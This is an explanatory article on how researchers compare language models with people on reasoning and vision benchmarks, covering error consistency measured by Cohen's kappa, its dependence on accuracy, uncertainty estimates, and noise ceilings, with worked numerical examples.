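# Using human behavioural benchmarks to judge whether AI models reason like people

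## What does it mean for a model to reason like a person?

A behavioural benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Psychologists use such sets to study how people reason, and AI researchers now give the same problems, or close copies of them, to language models. A language model is a neural network trained on large collections of text to predict the next token (a short piece of text). It answers a question by producing one token after another. Some models have had further training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call these reasoning models and the intermediate text a reasoning trace.

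Researchers have long compared people and models by their test scores, but models have now overtaken people on some well-known tests. One example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), the most capable models now score close to the ceiling on these puzzles, while people solve about 60 percent of the training set on a single attempt. A high score shows that a model can find the right grids, but not whether it finds them the way a person would.

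### Ten items and three solvers

Suppose a large group of people has taken a test of ten multiple-choice questions (items), each with one right answer and three wrong ones. The table gives the share of people who missed each item and the results of three solvers. The "typical person" gives the group's most common answer to each item. A letter in brackets marks the wrong option a solver chose.

| Item | People who miss it | Typical person | Model A | Model B |
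|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | right | right | wrong (C) |
| 2 | 3% | right | right | wrong (A) |
| 3 | 5% | right | right | wrong (D) |
| 4 | 10% | right | right | right |
| 5 | 15% | right | right | right |
| 6 | 20% | right | right | right |
| 7 | 25% | right | right | right |
| 8 | 65% | wrong (B) | wrong (B) | right |
| 9 | 75% | wrong (D) | wrong (A) | right |
| 10 | 80% | wrong (A) | wrong (C) | right |

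Accuracy is the share of items that a solver gets right, and here it is 70 percent for all three. The share of people who miss an item is a simple measure of its difficulty. These shares apply only to this group; schoolchildren and engineers would produce different ones. A solver's response pattern is the record of its answer to each item. The two models' patterns differ because Model A misses the three items that most people miss, while Model B misses three that nearly everyone gets right.

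Model A matches the typical person on all ten items, getting the same ones right and the same ones wrong. Model B matches the typical person on only four, the fewest possible when each gets three items wrong. Some matches would happen by chance, so researchers correct the count for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The typical person is also a simplification, since real people disagree with one another and no model can match them all.

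### Four claims of similarity

Someone who reports that a model reasons like a person may mean any of four things, which grow harder to establish down the list:

1. The model and people have the same average accuracy.
2. They get the same items right and wrong.
3. They give the same wrong answers, and the same changes to a problem help or hurt them both.
4. They reach their answers by the same process.

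Both models in the table are as accurate as people. Only Model A gets the same items wrong as people do, and it gives the typical person's wrong answer on only one of them, item 8.

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that a model reasons like a person, because many different sets of errors give the same score. There are 120 ways to miss three items out of ten, and all of them give 70 percent. A model that missed three items at random would miss the same three as the typical person once in 120 tries on average. If each item had four options and the model chose its wrong answers at random, it would match the person's wrong answers as well once in 3,240 tries. Matching errors can also come from the items themselves, since a long or badly worded item troubles almost any solver, and two solvers that work quite differently can both miss it.

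Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about averages on personality tests. Human averages on a 1-to-5 scale lie near the midpoint, and these tests word some items in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to every item can score in the human range. They conclude that similar averages are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a shared trait.

Real data, like the table, show a difference between how many items a model gets right and which ones. LeGris and colleagues gave 400 ARC puzzles to two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of effort. Qwen averaged 81 percent and GPT-OSS 72 percent at its highest effort, both well above people. But the puzzles that were hard for people only loosely matched those that were hard for the models. Across puzzles, the correlation between human and model success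 rates was between 0.30 and 0.34, where 1 would mean that both groups rank the puzzles identically and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. Correlations among the models were higher, from 0.49 to 0.82.

On some other tests, people and models tend to fail the same items. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers 160 items of abductive reasoning (inference to the most plausible explanation). People were right on 82.5 percent of the items that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but on only 47.8 percent of those it missed. Because the overlap varies between tests, a claim that people and models fail the same items has to specify the test.

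Choosing the same wrong answer as people is a closer match than just getting the same question wrong. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 four-option questions with records of real students' answers. When small models erred, they picked the students' most common wrong answer about half of the time, and larger models did so up to 59 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time. The paper also gave partial credit for choosing a less common wrong answer. For example, if 30 percent of students choose B, the most common wrong answer, and 20 percent choose C, a model that chooses C scores 20/30, or 0.67.

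Models can agree with people about which questions are hard but show little agreement in the errors they make. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models role-play classrooms of American students at different skill levels and answer 631 maths questions. The share of simulated students who got a question right tracked the share of real students who did, with a correlation of up to 0.82 for the oldest group. But the most common wrong answer among simulated students matched the most common one among real students on only about 31 to 47 percent of questions. Picking at random among three or four wrong options would match on 25 to 33 percent.

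The third claim also covers what happens when someone alters a problem. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) uses short everyday scenarios that differ by a word. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. People and models both do well on this version. When the soup is on the table instead, the better completion is that it gets colder, and both people and models often miss this. It is hard to tell from a single answer which features of the problem produced it, and comparing answers to two nearly identical problems helps.

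### Why answers do not reveal the process

None of this yet establishes the fourth claim. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same from outside, one clockwork and one digital. Both tell the time, but opening the digital clock wouldn't show how the clockwork one is built. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

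Cognitive scientists distinguish weak from strong equivalence, a distinction that Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, trace to Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also follow the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think strong equivalence is too strict a standard for comparing a brain with a computer. They would instead compare broader features of the activity, such as whether a solver tries, fails and revises. Anyone who claims that a model reasons by the same process as a person therefore needs to say how close a match they mean.

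In ARC, different procedures can produce the same answer. LeGris and colleagues used a language model to search for short programs that exactly reproduce the wrong grids that people had drawn. They found such programs for about half of the errors, with a median of two different programs per reproduced grid. For one participant's answer, one program used a fixed colour where the correct rule uses the rarest colour. Another made the same substitution and also changed a selection step. Both programs produced the participant's grid, so the grid alone cannot distinguish between them.

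A correct answer doesn't show that a model reasoned like a person either. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked reasoning models to state the rule they had found in puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC. One puzzle shows a line of colours, and the answer is the middle one. A human participant described the rule that way. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as number codes, gave a different rule: find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits all the worked examples and happens to give the right answer, but it has nothing to do with which colour is in the middle.

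Researchers can use a model's reasoning trace to judge how it reasons, but only with caution. Richardson and colleagues describe traces as at best a partial and unreliable record of the computation that produced the answer, since a model can write plausible steps that played little part in that computation.

Behavioural evidence can more easily rule out a similarity between a model and people than establish one. Guest and Martin start from the conditional that if a model does what people do, its behaviour should match theirs. Inferring from a mismatch that the model does something else is valid, but inferring from a match that it does what people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Anyone who says that Model B reasons like a person therefore has to explain why it fails item 1, which 98 percent of people get right.

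Cognitive scientists separate performance, which is what a solver does on a test, from competence, which is the ability that the test should reveal. A solver can succeed without competence or fail despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a knowledgeable student who fails out of anxiety. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, adds an example from the study of infants. Babies have poor motor control and drop their toys as though they had no idea of gravity. Yet they stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them objects that float without support, which suggests they know that unsupported objects should fall.

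Language models can do badly on a reasoning test because they misread the puzzle. When Beger and colleagues presented the ConceptARC puzzles as images instead of text, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 77 percent to 6 percent at the same effort setting. Yet a substantial share of the rules that the models stated for the images captured the intended idea. The models had trouble with the picture, such as working out the size of the grid, and someone who saw only the score might have concluded that they had no grasp of the concept.

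A mismatch between a model and people therefore counts against a claimed similarity to the extent that the test was fair to both. Firestone gives the example of Nim, a chimpanzee who still differed from humans on a fairer test. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught Nim sign language, but he did not acquire its grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily, and anthropocentric bias is dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a recognisably human way.

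### Human-like is not the same as correct

A Model C that got all ten items right would be the best solver in the table, but it would resemble the typical person less than Model A does because it would avoid the three human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan found this pattern in real models. People averaged 71 percent on their scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent, but their answers matched the human ones less closely than those of gemma-4-12b, a small model that scored only 61 percent and fitted the human data best. Acquaye and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated classrooms, where models that were weaker at mathematics were often better at predicting what real students would find hard.

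A model's method can also be sound without resembling a person's. Beger and colleagues label Claude's sorting rule "correct-unintended" and stress that they do not regard such rules as incorrect. Conversely, a model that is misled by the soup on the table makes a very human error.

Which standard matters depends on what someone wants from the model. A person who hands work to a model mostly wants correct answers, but has to guess where it will fail, and people guess much as they would about a colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 such judgments for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised the estimate. In the table, a user who watched Model B solve item 10 would readily trust it with item 1. Vafa and colleagues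 found that when mistakes have serious consequences, the more capable models of that time, including GPT-4, could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because early successes had made people overconfident.

People make the same sort of guess from test scores. A person who does well on an intelligence test can usually do many other things, because psychologists built and calibrated the test on people for whom that holds. Sühr and colleagues compare testing a language model this way to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

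When researchers use models as stand-ins for human participants, human-likeness is itself the goal, and the similarity they need depends on the task. Acquaye's simulated students can be of some use to a test publisher who wants to screen out items that are too hard, but a teacher who wants to know which misconception lies behind the wrong answers cannot yet rely on them. Psychologists who offer a model as an explanation of human thought need the strongest of the four claims, that the model and people share a process. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a match in behaviour can overstate how much the model explains.

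## How are a model's answers compared with people's, item by item?

Counting the items on which two solvers match, as in the ten-item test, can mislead, because two solvers who are usually right will usually match. Researchers therefore measure error consistency, which is how much more often two solvers are both right or both wrong on an item than their accuracies alone would produce. They use Cohen's kappa, a statistic Jacob Cohen published in 1960, which psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether two raters agree. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted it to compare people's errors with those of neural networks.

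### Calculating kappa

The calculation has four steps:

1. Mark every answer right or wrong. Both solvers must have answered the same items.
2. Find the observed agreement, p_obs. This is the share of items on which both solvers are right or both are wrong.
3. Find the expected agreement, p_exp, for two solvers whose errors are unrelated. If their accuracies are a and b, both are right by chance on a share ab of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b). The expected agreement is the sum of the two.
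4. Subtract and rescale: kappa = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that agreement could be. A kappa of 1 means that the solvers always succeed and fail on the same items. A kappa of 0 means that they agree as often as unrelated solvers would, and a negative kappa means that each tends to fail where the other succeeds.

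Suppose a person and a model answer 100 items with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 items, so p_obs is 0.80. Since both are 80 percent accurate, p_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

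Correcting for chance agreement matters most when both solvers are very accurate. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two solvers who are each 95 percent accurate must agree on at least 90 percent of items. On a 100-item test each makes five errors, so if they never miss the same item, they disagree on ten. Their 90 percent agreement is slightly below the 90.5 percent expected if their errors were independent, so kappa is −0.05.

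In the ten-item test, Model A has a kappa of 1 with the typical person. Model B agrees with the typical person on 40 percent of items, but chance would give 58 percent agreement, so its kappa is −0.43.

### How accuracy limits the score

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance given the two accuracies, but those accuracies still limit the values it can take. Suppose people score 70 percent on a 100-item test and a model scores 95 percent. Even if people also miss all five items the model misses, the two disagree on the other 25 items that people miss. Observed agreement is then at most 0.75 and expected agreement is 0.68, so kappa cannot exceed 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22. If a is the lower accuracy and b the higher, the highest possible kappa is 2a(1 − b) / (a + b − 2ab). The table shows the range of possible kappa values when people score 70 percent.

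| Model's accuracy | Lowest possible kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.43 | 1.00 |
| 80% | −0.32 | 0.74 |
| 90% | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| 95% | −0.09 | 0.22 |
| 99% | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The result in the last row is the same for any human score short of perfect. A model that makes no errors agrees with a person only on the items the person gets right. The agreement expected by chance is the same, so kappa is 0. Model C got all ten items right, so its kappa is 0 with every solver who makes a mistake. If both solvers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

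The limit on kappa depends on both solvers' accuracies, not only on the gap between them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) shows that for an accuracy gap of d, kappa can never exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). For a gap of 25 points this gives 0.53, but two solvers can reach it only if their accuracies are equally far above and below 50 percent. For accuracies of 70 and 95 percent the limit is much lower, as the table shows.

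A kappa near zero can mean that a model's errors are unrelated to people's, or that the model makes very few errors. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues wrote that zero error consistency implies that two solvers do not use the same strategy. That does not follow when one of them is close to perfect, as the best models now are on many reasoning tests.

### Kappa as a rate of copying

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, suggest an everyday meaning for kappa. They imagine a solver who copies whether another solver is right or wrong on a certain share of items and answers the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied, so a kappa of 0.375 corresponds to copying on 37.5% of items.

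In the worked example, the model's pattern of errors looks as it would if the model had copied the person on 37.5 of the 100 items, though it did not really copy anyone. At 80 percent accuracy, both would be right on 30 of those items and wrong on 7.5. On the other 62.5 items, both would be right on 40 and wrong on 2.5 by chance. The totals are 70 and 10, as in the table.

When the accuracies differ, kappa is the share copied multiplied by a correction factor that depends on who copies whom. If the model copies the person, the factor is 2a(1 − a) / (a + b − 2ab), where a is the person's accuracy and b is the model's. For example, the model at 95 percent makes all five of its errors on items that people miss, and people score 70 percent. This pattern would arise if the model copied people on a sixth of the items and got the rest right, or if people copied the model on 74 percent of the items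 and got the rest wrong. Both accounts fit a kappa of 0.22, so anyone who reads kappa as copying has to state the direction.

When people get half the items right, the factor is exactly 1, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing items that people get right half the time, so that kappa equals the share of results the model copied from them. This makes the score easier to interpret but does not remove the limit. On a 100-item test of this kind, a model that scores 95 percent makes five errors where people make 50, so it can have copied at most 10 percent of their results. Klein and colleagues also suggest accuracies around 75 percent and no higher than 90, partly because people lose motivation when a test is too hard. If a researcher follows that advice, kappa equals the copied share only when the model and people are equally accurate.

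### What the method found in vision

Most of the evidence on error consistency comes from tests of object recognition in pictures. In the 1960s, the psychologist David Green argued that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli, not just averages. Geirhos and colleagues took up this idea, reusing an experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. On 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. CORnet-S, a network its designers modelled on the brain's visual areas, agreed no better with people (0.066) but agreed closely with ResNet-50 (0.711).

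Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies. They considered shared errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, so they did not claim that a high kappa would have shown that the strategies were the same.

The larger study of 2021 covered 52 models and 17 kinds of altered picture, with 85,120 responses from 90 people. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions from the web, had the highest average kappa with people, at 0.281. Noisy Student was the most accurate model, recognising 83 percent of the pictures, but its kappa was only 0.169. On five kinds of picture, including sketches and silhouettes, people did better than the models, and the more accurate models made errors that were more like people's. On the other 12, the models did better than people, and the more accurate models had no higher kappa. Geirhos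 and colleagues treated this as a real difference in behaviour. Part of it may be arithmetic, since the highest possible kappa falls as a model's accuracy rises further above people's.

The same doubt applies to a later study, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 people and 58 models on pictures with new, very artificial distortions, such as a photograph rebuilt from tiles of other photographs. The best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions. Kappa between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, so Li and colleagues inferred that the models use different strategies from people. But on three of the six distortions the best model was far more accurate than the best person, and a gap of that size keeps kappa low whatever strategy the model uses.

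### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa from a few hundred items is imprecise because each item can shift it, and for years researchers published such values without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate the margin by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have as many as the original test had. They keep both solvers' results for each item drawn and calculate kappa on the new set. They repeat this many times and use the middle 95 percent of the values as the range.

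These ranges are wide. In simulated data with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval at 400 trials was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so the interval for the 100-item example would be around 0.4 wide, and its kappa of 0.375 would be barely distinguishable from a weak or a strong match. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver. With few trials and very accurate solvers, the estimate is also too low on average, because some resampled sets contain no errors by one solver and so give a kappa of 0.

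Klein and colleagues then calculated uncertainty intervals for the results of the 52 vision models. People were still more consistent with one another than any model was with them, but many differences between models were no longer clear. Every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data cannot show which of two closely ranked models errs more like a person.

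Klein and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare the original ranking with rankings from 10,000 resampled versions of the data. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It averaged 0.88, which they describe as an 88 percent chance that a pair keeps its order, though by the definition of tau the figure should be 94 percent. The ranking can therefore distinguish models near the top from models near the bottom, but not models in adjacent places. Brain-Score is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour. Klein and colleagues estimated that any of the models it ranked second to tenth on this measure could have been the second best.

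In the 2021 data, the two people in a human pair had similar accuracies, but the person and the model in many mixed pairs did not. Klein and colleagues note that human pairs could therefore be expected to have higher kappas from the outset, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing people with machines.

### Silhouettes and recent models

In *More Accurate, Less Human* (August 2026), Athreya and Malladi extended the comparison to recent commercial models. They tested 45 models on four tasks from Gestalt psychology, the study of how people group the parts of a scene into wholes. The tasks were to name the object in a black silhouette, pick the odd one out of three colours, pick the odd one out of three objects, and count the differently coloured series in a scatterplot. The researchers scored the models against published data instead of recruiting new participants. Kappa is available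 only for the silhouette task, because no other task had both a correct answer and individual human responses that could differ from it. The task used 80 silhouettes, each with answers from ten people.

Athreya and Malladi compared each model with the group's pass rate on each silhouette, meaning the share of the ten who recognised it, where Geirhos and colleagues had compared it with one person at a time. This lets them rewrite the formula:

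kappa = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − p_exp)

Here m is 1 if the model got the item right and 0 otherwise, and p is the item's pass rate. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of m × p minus the product of the averages of m and p. It is positive when the model tends to succeed on the silhouettes that more people recognise. Kappa therefore measures whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for the model. The identity also holds for a single person, with p equal to 1 or 0. In the worked example the covariance is 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.06, and doubling it gives the 0.12 at the top of the fraction.

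The table gives some of the results. The figure for people is the average kappa between two of the ten.

| Solver | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with one another. Athreya and Malladi compare SigLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, with Claude Opus 4.6. SigLIP recognised more silhouettes, but its successes correlated less closely with human pass rates (0.53, against 0.81 for Claude).

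A model that is nearly always right has almost no variation left to share with people, which limits how high its kappa can be. The claim that accuracy leaves kappa free to vary, because accuracy is an average and covariance is not, is therefore overstated. For a single person with 71.9 percent accuracy, the highest possible kappa is about 0.85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.66 with SigLIP, so some of the contrast between the two models comes from SigLIP's greater accuracy. Other pairs in the table are better evidence that kappa can differ for reasons besides accuracy. ViT-B/16, an older image classifier, and GPT-5.5 recognised equally many silhouettes, yet their kappas are 0.218 and 0.510. GPT-5.4-Pro has both higher accuracy and a higher kappa than SigLIP.

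These values are also uncertain because there are only 80 silhouettes. Based on simulations by Klein and colleagues, comparing two individual solvers on so few items would give an interval wider than 0.4. Averaging ten people's answers reduces the noise in the human data but not in the model's. Athreya and Malladi note that directly testing the difference between two models on the same images would be more precise than comparing their separate intervals.

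Agreement on silhouettes did not carry over to the other tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to pick the odd one out of three objects, it made the usual human choice 40 percent of the time. SigLIP did so 46 percent of the time, and a model that always picked the object in the same position would have scored 39 percent.

### Agreement that comes from answering habits

Two solvers can also have a high kappa because they share a response bias. Suppose two models answer C to every question on a four-option test. Both are right whenever C is correct and wrong otherwise, so their kappa is 1, even though their answers don't depend on the questions. Shuffling each question's options separately for each model would remove this agreement.

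Qian and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in the vision data. The networks had learned 1,000 narrow categories, such as breeds of dog, and Geirhos and colleagues converted these into the 16 broad ones by averaging the probabilities within each group. According to Qian and colleagues, averaging made the networks favour the same categories, which inflated the kappas between them. When they replaced the averaging with a classifier fitted to the broad categories, the agreement among networks no longer looked exceptional. Geirhos and colleagues had defended averaging as the mathematically optimal conversion, so the two groups disagree about how to turn a network's output into an answer that can be compared with a person's.

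Qian and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each solver leans towards one category over another on each picture, then correlating these leanings between solvers instead of the final choices. A general preference for one category then doesn't affect the correlation. With recordings from the visual areas of two macaques, the correlation was 0.57 between the animals and averaged 0.29 between animals and networks. The method needs either access to a solver's internal activity or a test with only two options, so it is hard to apply to a commercial model that returns only its answer to a four-option question.

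### Choosing another measure

Instead of kappa, researchers often report the correlation between a model's results and human pass rates, as LeGris and colleagues did for the ARC puzzles. When two solvers each answer once and are equally accurate, the correlation equals kappa. A difference in accuracy lowers the correlation less than it lowers kappa. If a person scores 70 percent and a model 95 percent, the highest possible correlation is 0.35 and the highest possible kappa is 0.22. If the model attempts each item many times, it has a success rate for each one. A model whose success rate is 20 points above people's on every item can still correlate perfectly with them.

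Geirhos and colleagues rejected correlation because it does not measure agreement. This can be an advantage when a model is much stronger than people, because correlation shows whether the items hardest for the model are also the hardest for people. But it ignores which wrong answers the model gives. Human pass rates also hide differences between individuals, and chance variation in those rates lowers the correlation. Researchers allow for this variation with a noise ceiling.

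Kappa also ignores which wrong answers were chosen. In the worked example, it would be 0.375 whether the person and the model chose the same wrong option on all ten items they both missed or on none. A better measure of whether a model shares people's misconceptions is how often its errors match the most common human mistake, as Liu and colleagues checked with students.

The measure's weakness is that it covers only the questions a model gets wrong. The smallest Qwen model in the study missed 1,781 of the 3,202 questions, and one six times its size missed 1,078, so their scores are based on different sets of questions. There would be few questions to score for a very strong model. The measure also doesn't show whether a model makes mistakes on the same questions as people. A model might miss a question that 98 percent of students get right and still count as humanlike because it chose the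 same option as most of the other 2 percent.

Some measures count both right and wrong answers. Klein and colleagues mention a version of kappa for language models that compares the answers themselves and adjusts the expected agreement for accuracy. Athreya and Malladi count how often a model gives the most common human answer, right or wrong. SigLIP named 67 of the 80 silhouettes correctly but gave the most common human answer on only 60. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct on 62 and gave the most common human answer on 65, so it must have made some of the same mistakes as people. This count doesn't correct for chance agreement, and it treats items on which nine of ten people agreed the same as items on which people were split.

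Comparing whole distributions of answers shows whether a model and people choose the same wrong answers equally often. Suppose 40 percent of people choose A, the right answer, while 30 percent choose B, 20 percent C and 10 percent D. Suppose also that a model, asked the same question many times, chooses A 40 percent of the time, B 10 percent, C 20 percent and D 30 percent. The model is as accurate as people on this item, but 20 percent of its answers would have to move from D to B to match theirs. Statisticians call this share the total variation distance, here 0.2. A model that always gave the right answer would be at a distance of 0.6. This measure suits researchers who want a model to stand in for a population.

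Comparing distributions of answers requires many human answers per item, and the result depends on how researchers obtain the model's distribution. Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37 when the models were shown all the options and picked a letter, but between 0.13 and 0.18 for the same models when the researchers instead calculated the probability of each option's text on its own.

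A model can also match a group's average answers without matching any individual in the group. Suppose half the group always falls for a certain kind of trick question and the other half never does. A model with a 50% chance of falling for each such question would match the group's average on all of them but answer like none of its members. Pooling answers across items loses more information, because it hides which items each solver got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues object to measures that do this, including tables of how often solvers confuse one category with another. Two solvers would have the same entry in such a table if each mistook a tenth of all dogs for cats, even if they were never wrong about the same dog.

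## How much agreement is possible when people disagree with each other?

On the silhouette task, the average kappa between two people was only 0.489, so perfect agreement with people is the wrong target for a model. Researchers instead estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach in predicting a set of human data, given the variation in those data. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.70 with human pass rates has almost no room to improve if the ceiling is 0.72, but a good deal if the ceiling is 0.95.

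The idea comes from neuroscience, where the same picture produces a different brain recording each time a person sees it. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* (2024) applies it to a test of unconscious attitudes and notes that it suits any measurement known to be noisy. Answers to reasoning problems are noisy too, because people guess, make slips and change their minds.

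### Deriving the ceiling

In the ten-item test, 25 percent of people miss item 7. If researchers give it to ten people, two or three will probably miss it, but occasionally none or five will. The share of participants who miss an item therefore has a repeatable part, which is the share in the whole population, and some sampling noise, which depends on who took part and how they happened to answer that day.

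The ceiling follows in four steps. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, a tutorial post of that title, gives the full proof.

1. For each item, write the observed average as Y = S + E, where S is the repeatable part and E is the noise.
2. The noise is unrelated to S, so the variances add: Var(Y) = Var(S) + Var(E). Each variance describes how much a quantity differs from item to item.
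3. A model's prediction depends only on the item, and the noise would come out differently in a new sample. The model can predict S but not E, and no prediction correlates better with Y than S itself does.
4. The covariance of S and Y is Var(S). Dividing it by the standard deviations of S and Y gives their correlation, which is the ceiling: √(Var(S) / Var(Y)).

The fraction inside the square root is the reliability of the averages, meaning the share of their variance that would repeat in a new sample. The square root of that share is the ceiling, the correlation a perfect model would reach. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) point out in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* that a real model also falls short because it has learned from limited data, which this ceiling doesn't account for.

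The ten-item test shows how the ceiling depends on the number of participants. Suppose everyone in the population has a chance of missing each item equal to the share for that item in the table. The variance of the ten shares is 0.086. If a share p of people miss an item, the noise variance with n participants is p(1 − p)/n, which averages 0.124/n over the ten items. With ten participants, the reliability is 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.012), or about 0.87.

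| Participants per item | Reliability of the averages | Ceiling on the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

People disagree just as much in the bottom row as in the top row. Disagreement limits how well a model can predict one person, but with enough participants, it hardly limits how well a model can predict the average.

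The ceiling also depends on the items. Suppose that on another test, about 30 percent of people miss each item, and this error rate has a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points across items. With ten participants, the ceiling would be 0.33, because the items differ so little in difficulty that most of the variation in the data is noise. A noise ceiling therefore applies only to the items and participants used to calculate it.

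### Estimating it from two halves of the data

Researchers can't observe S directly, so they estimate the reliability from how closely two halves of the data agree. They divide the participants at random into two equal groups, calculate each item's average in each group, and correlate the two sets of averages across items. They repeat this for many random splits and average the correlations to get the split-half reliability, r. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so only the repeatable part can make the halves agree.

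Each half contains only half of the participants, so r understates the reliability of the full data. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a correction for this in 1910. Psychologists first used it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is longer. With k times as much data, the reliability rises from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The full data has twice as many participants as each half, so k is 2 and the corrected reliability is 2r / (1 + r). In the table above, doubling the participants from 10 to 20 raises the reliability from 0.87 to 0.93, as the formula predicts.

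Suppose the two halves of a data set correlate at 0.60, and a model's predictions correlate at 0.70 with the averages across all participants.

1. The reliability of the full data is 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75.
2. The ceiling on the correlation is √0.75 = 0.87.
3. The model accounts for 0.70², or 49 percent, of the variance in the averages.
4. Only 75 percent of that variance is repeatable, so the model explains 0.49 / 0.75, or 65 percent, of what any model could explain.

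*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) uses the same ratio, with separate training runs in place of participants, to judge how well various signals predict which problems a model will improve on with further training. On the correlation scale, the model in the example reaches 0.70 / 0.87, or 81 percent, of the ceiling. This is the same result as the 65 percent figure, since 0.81 squared is 0.65.

### The missing square root

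The model's correlation of 0.70 is 81 percent of the highest possible correlation. An easy mistake is to stop after the first step and treat 0.75 as the maximum, which gives 0.70 / 0.75, or 93 percent.

It is easy to mistake split-half reliability for the highest correlation a model can reach with human averages, because reliability is itself a correlation. But both halves of the human data are noisy, whereas only the human side is noisy when researchers correlate a model with human averages, so that correlation can go higher. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) explain in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* that reliability is the most variance a perfect model could explain, and that the highest correlation it could reach is the square root of the reliability. They also surveyed published studies, in which the most common reading of these ceilings appeared to leave out the square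 root.

The error always overstates the model's progress, and it grows as the data become less reliable. The overstatement is about 3 percent at a reliability of 0.95 and 58 percent at 0.40. In the worked example, a perfect model would appear to reach 115 percent of the ceiling.

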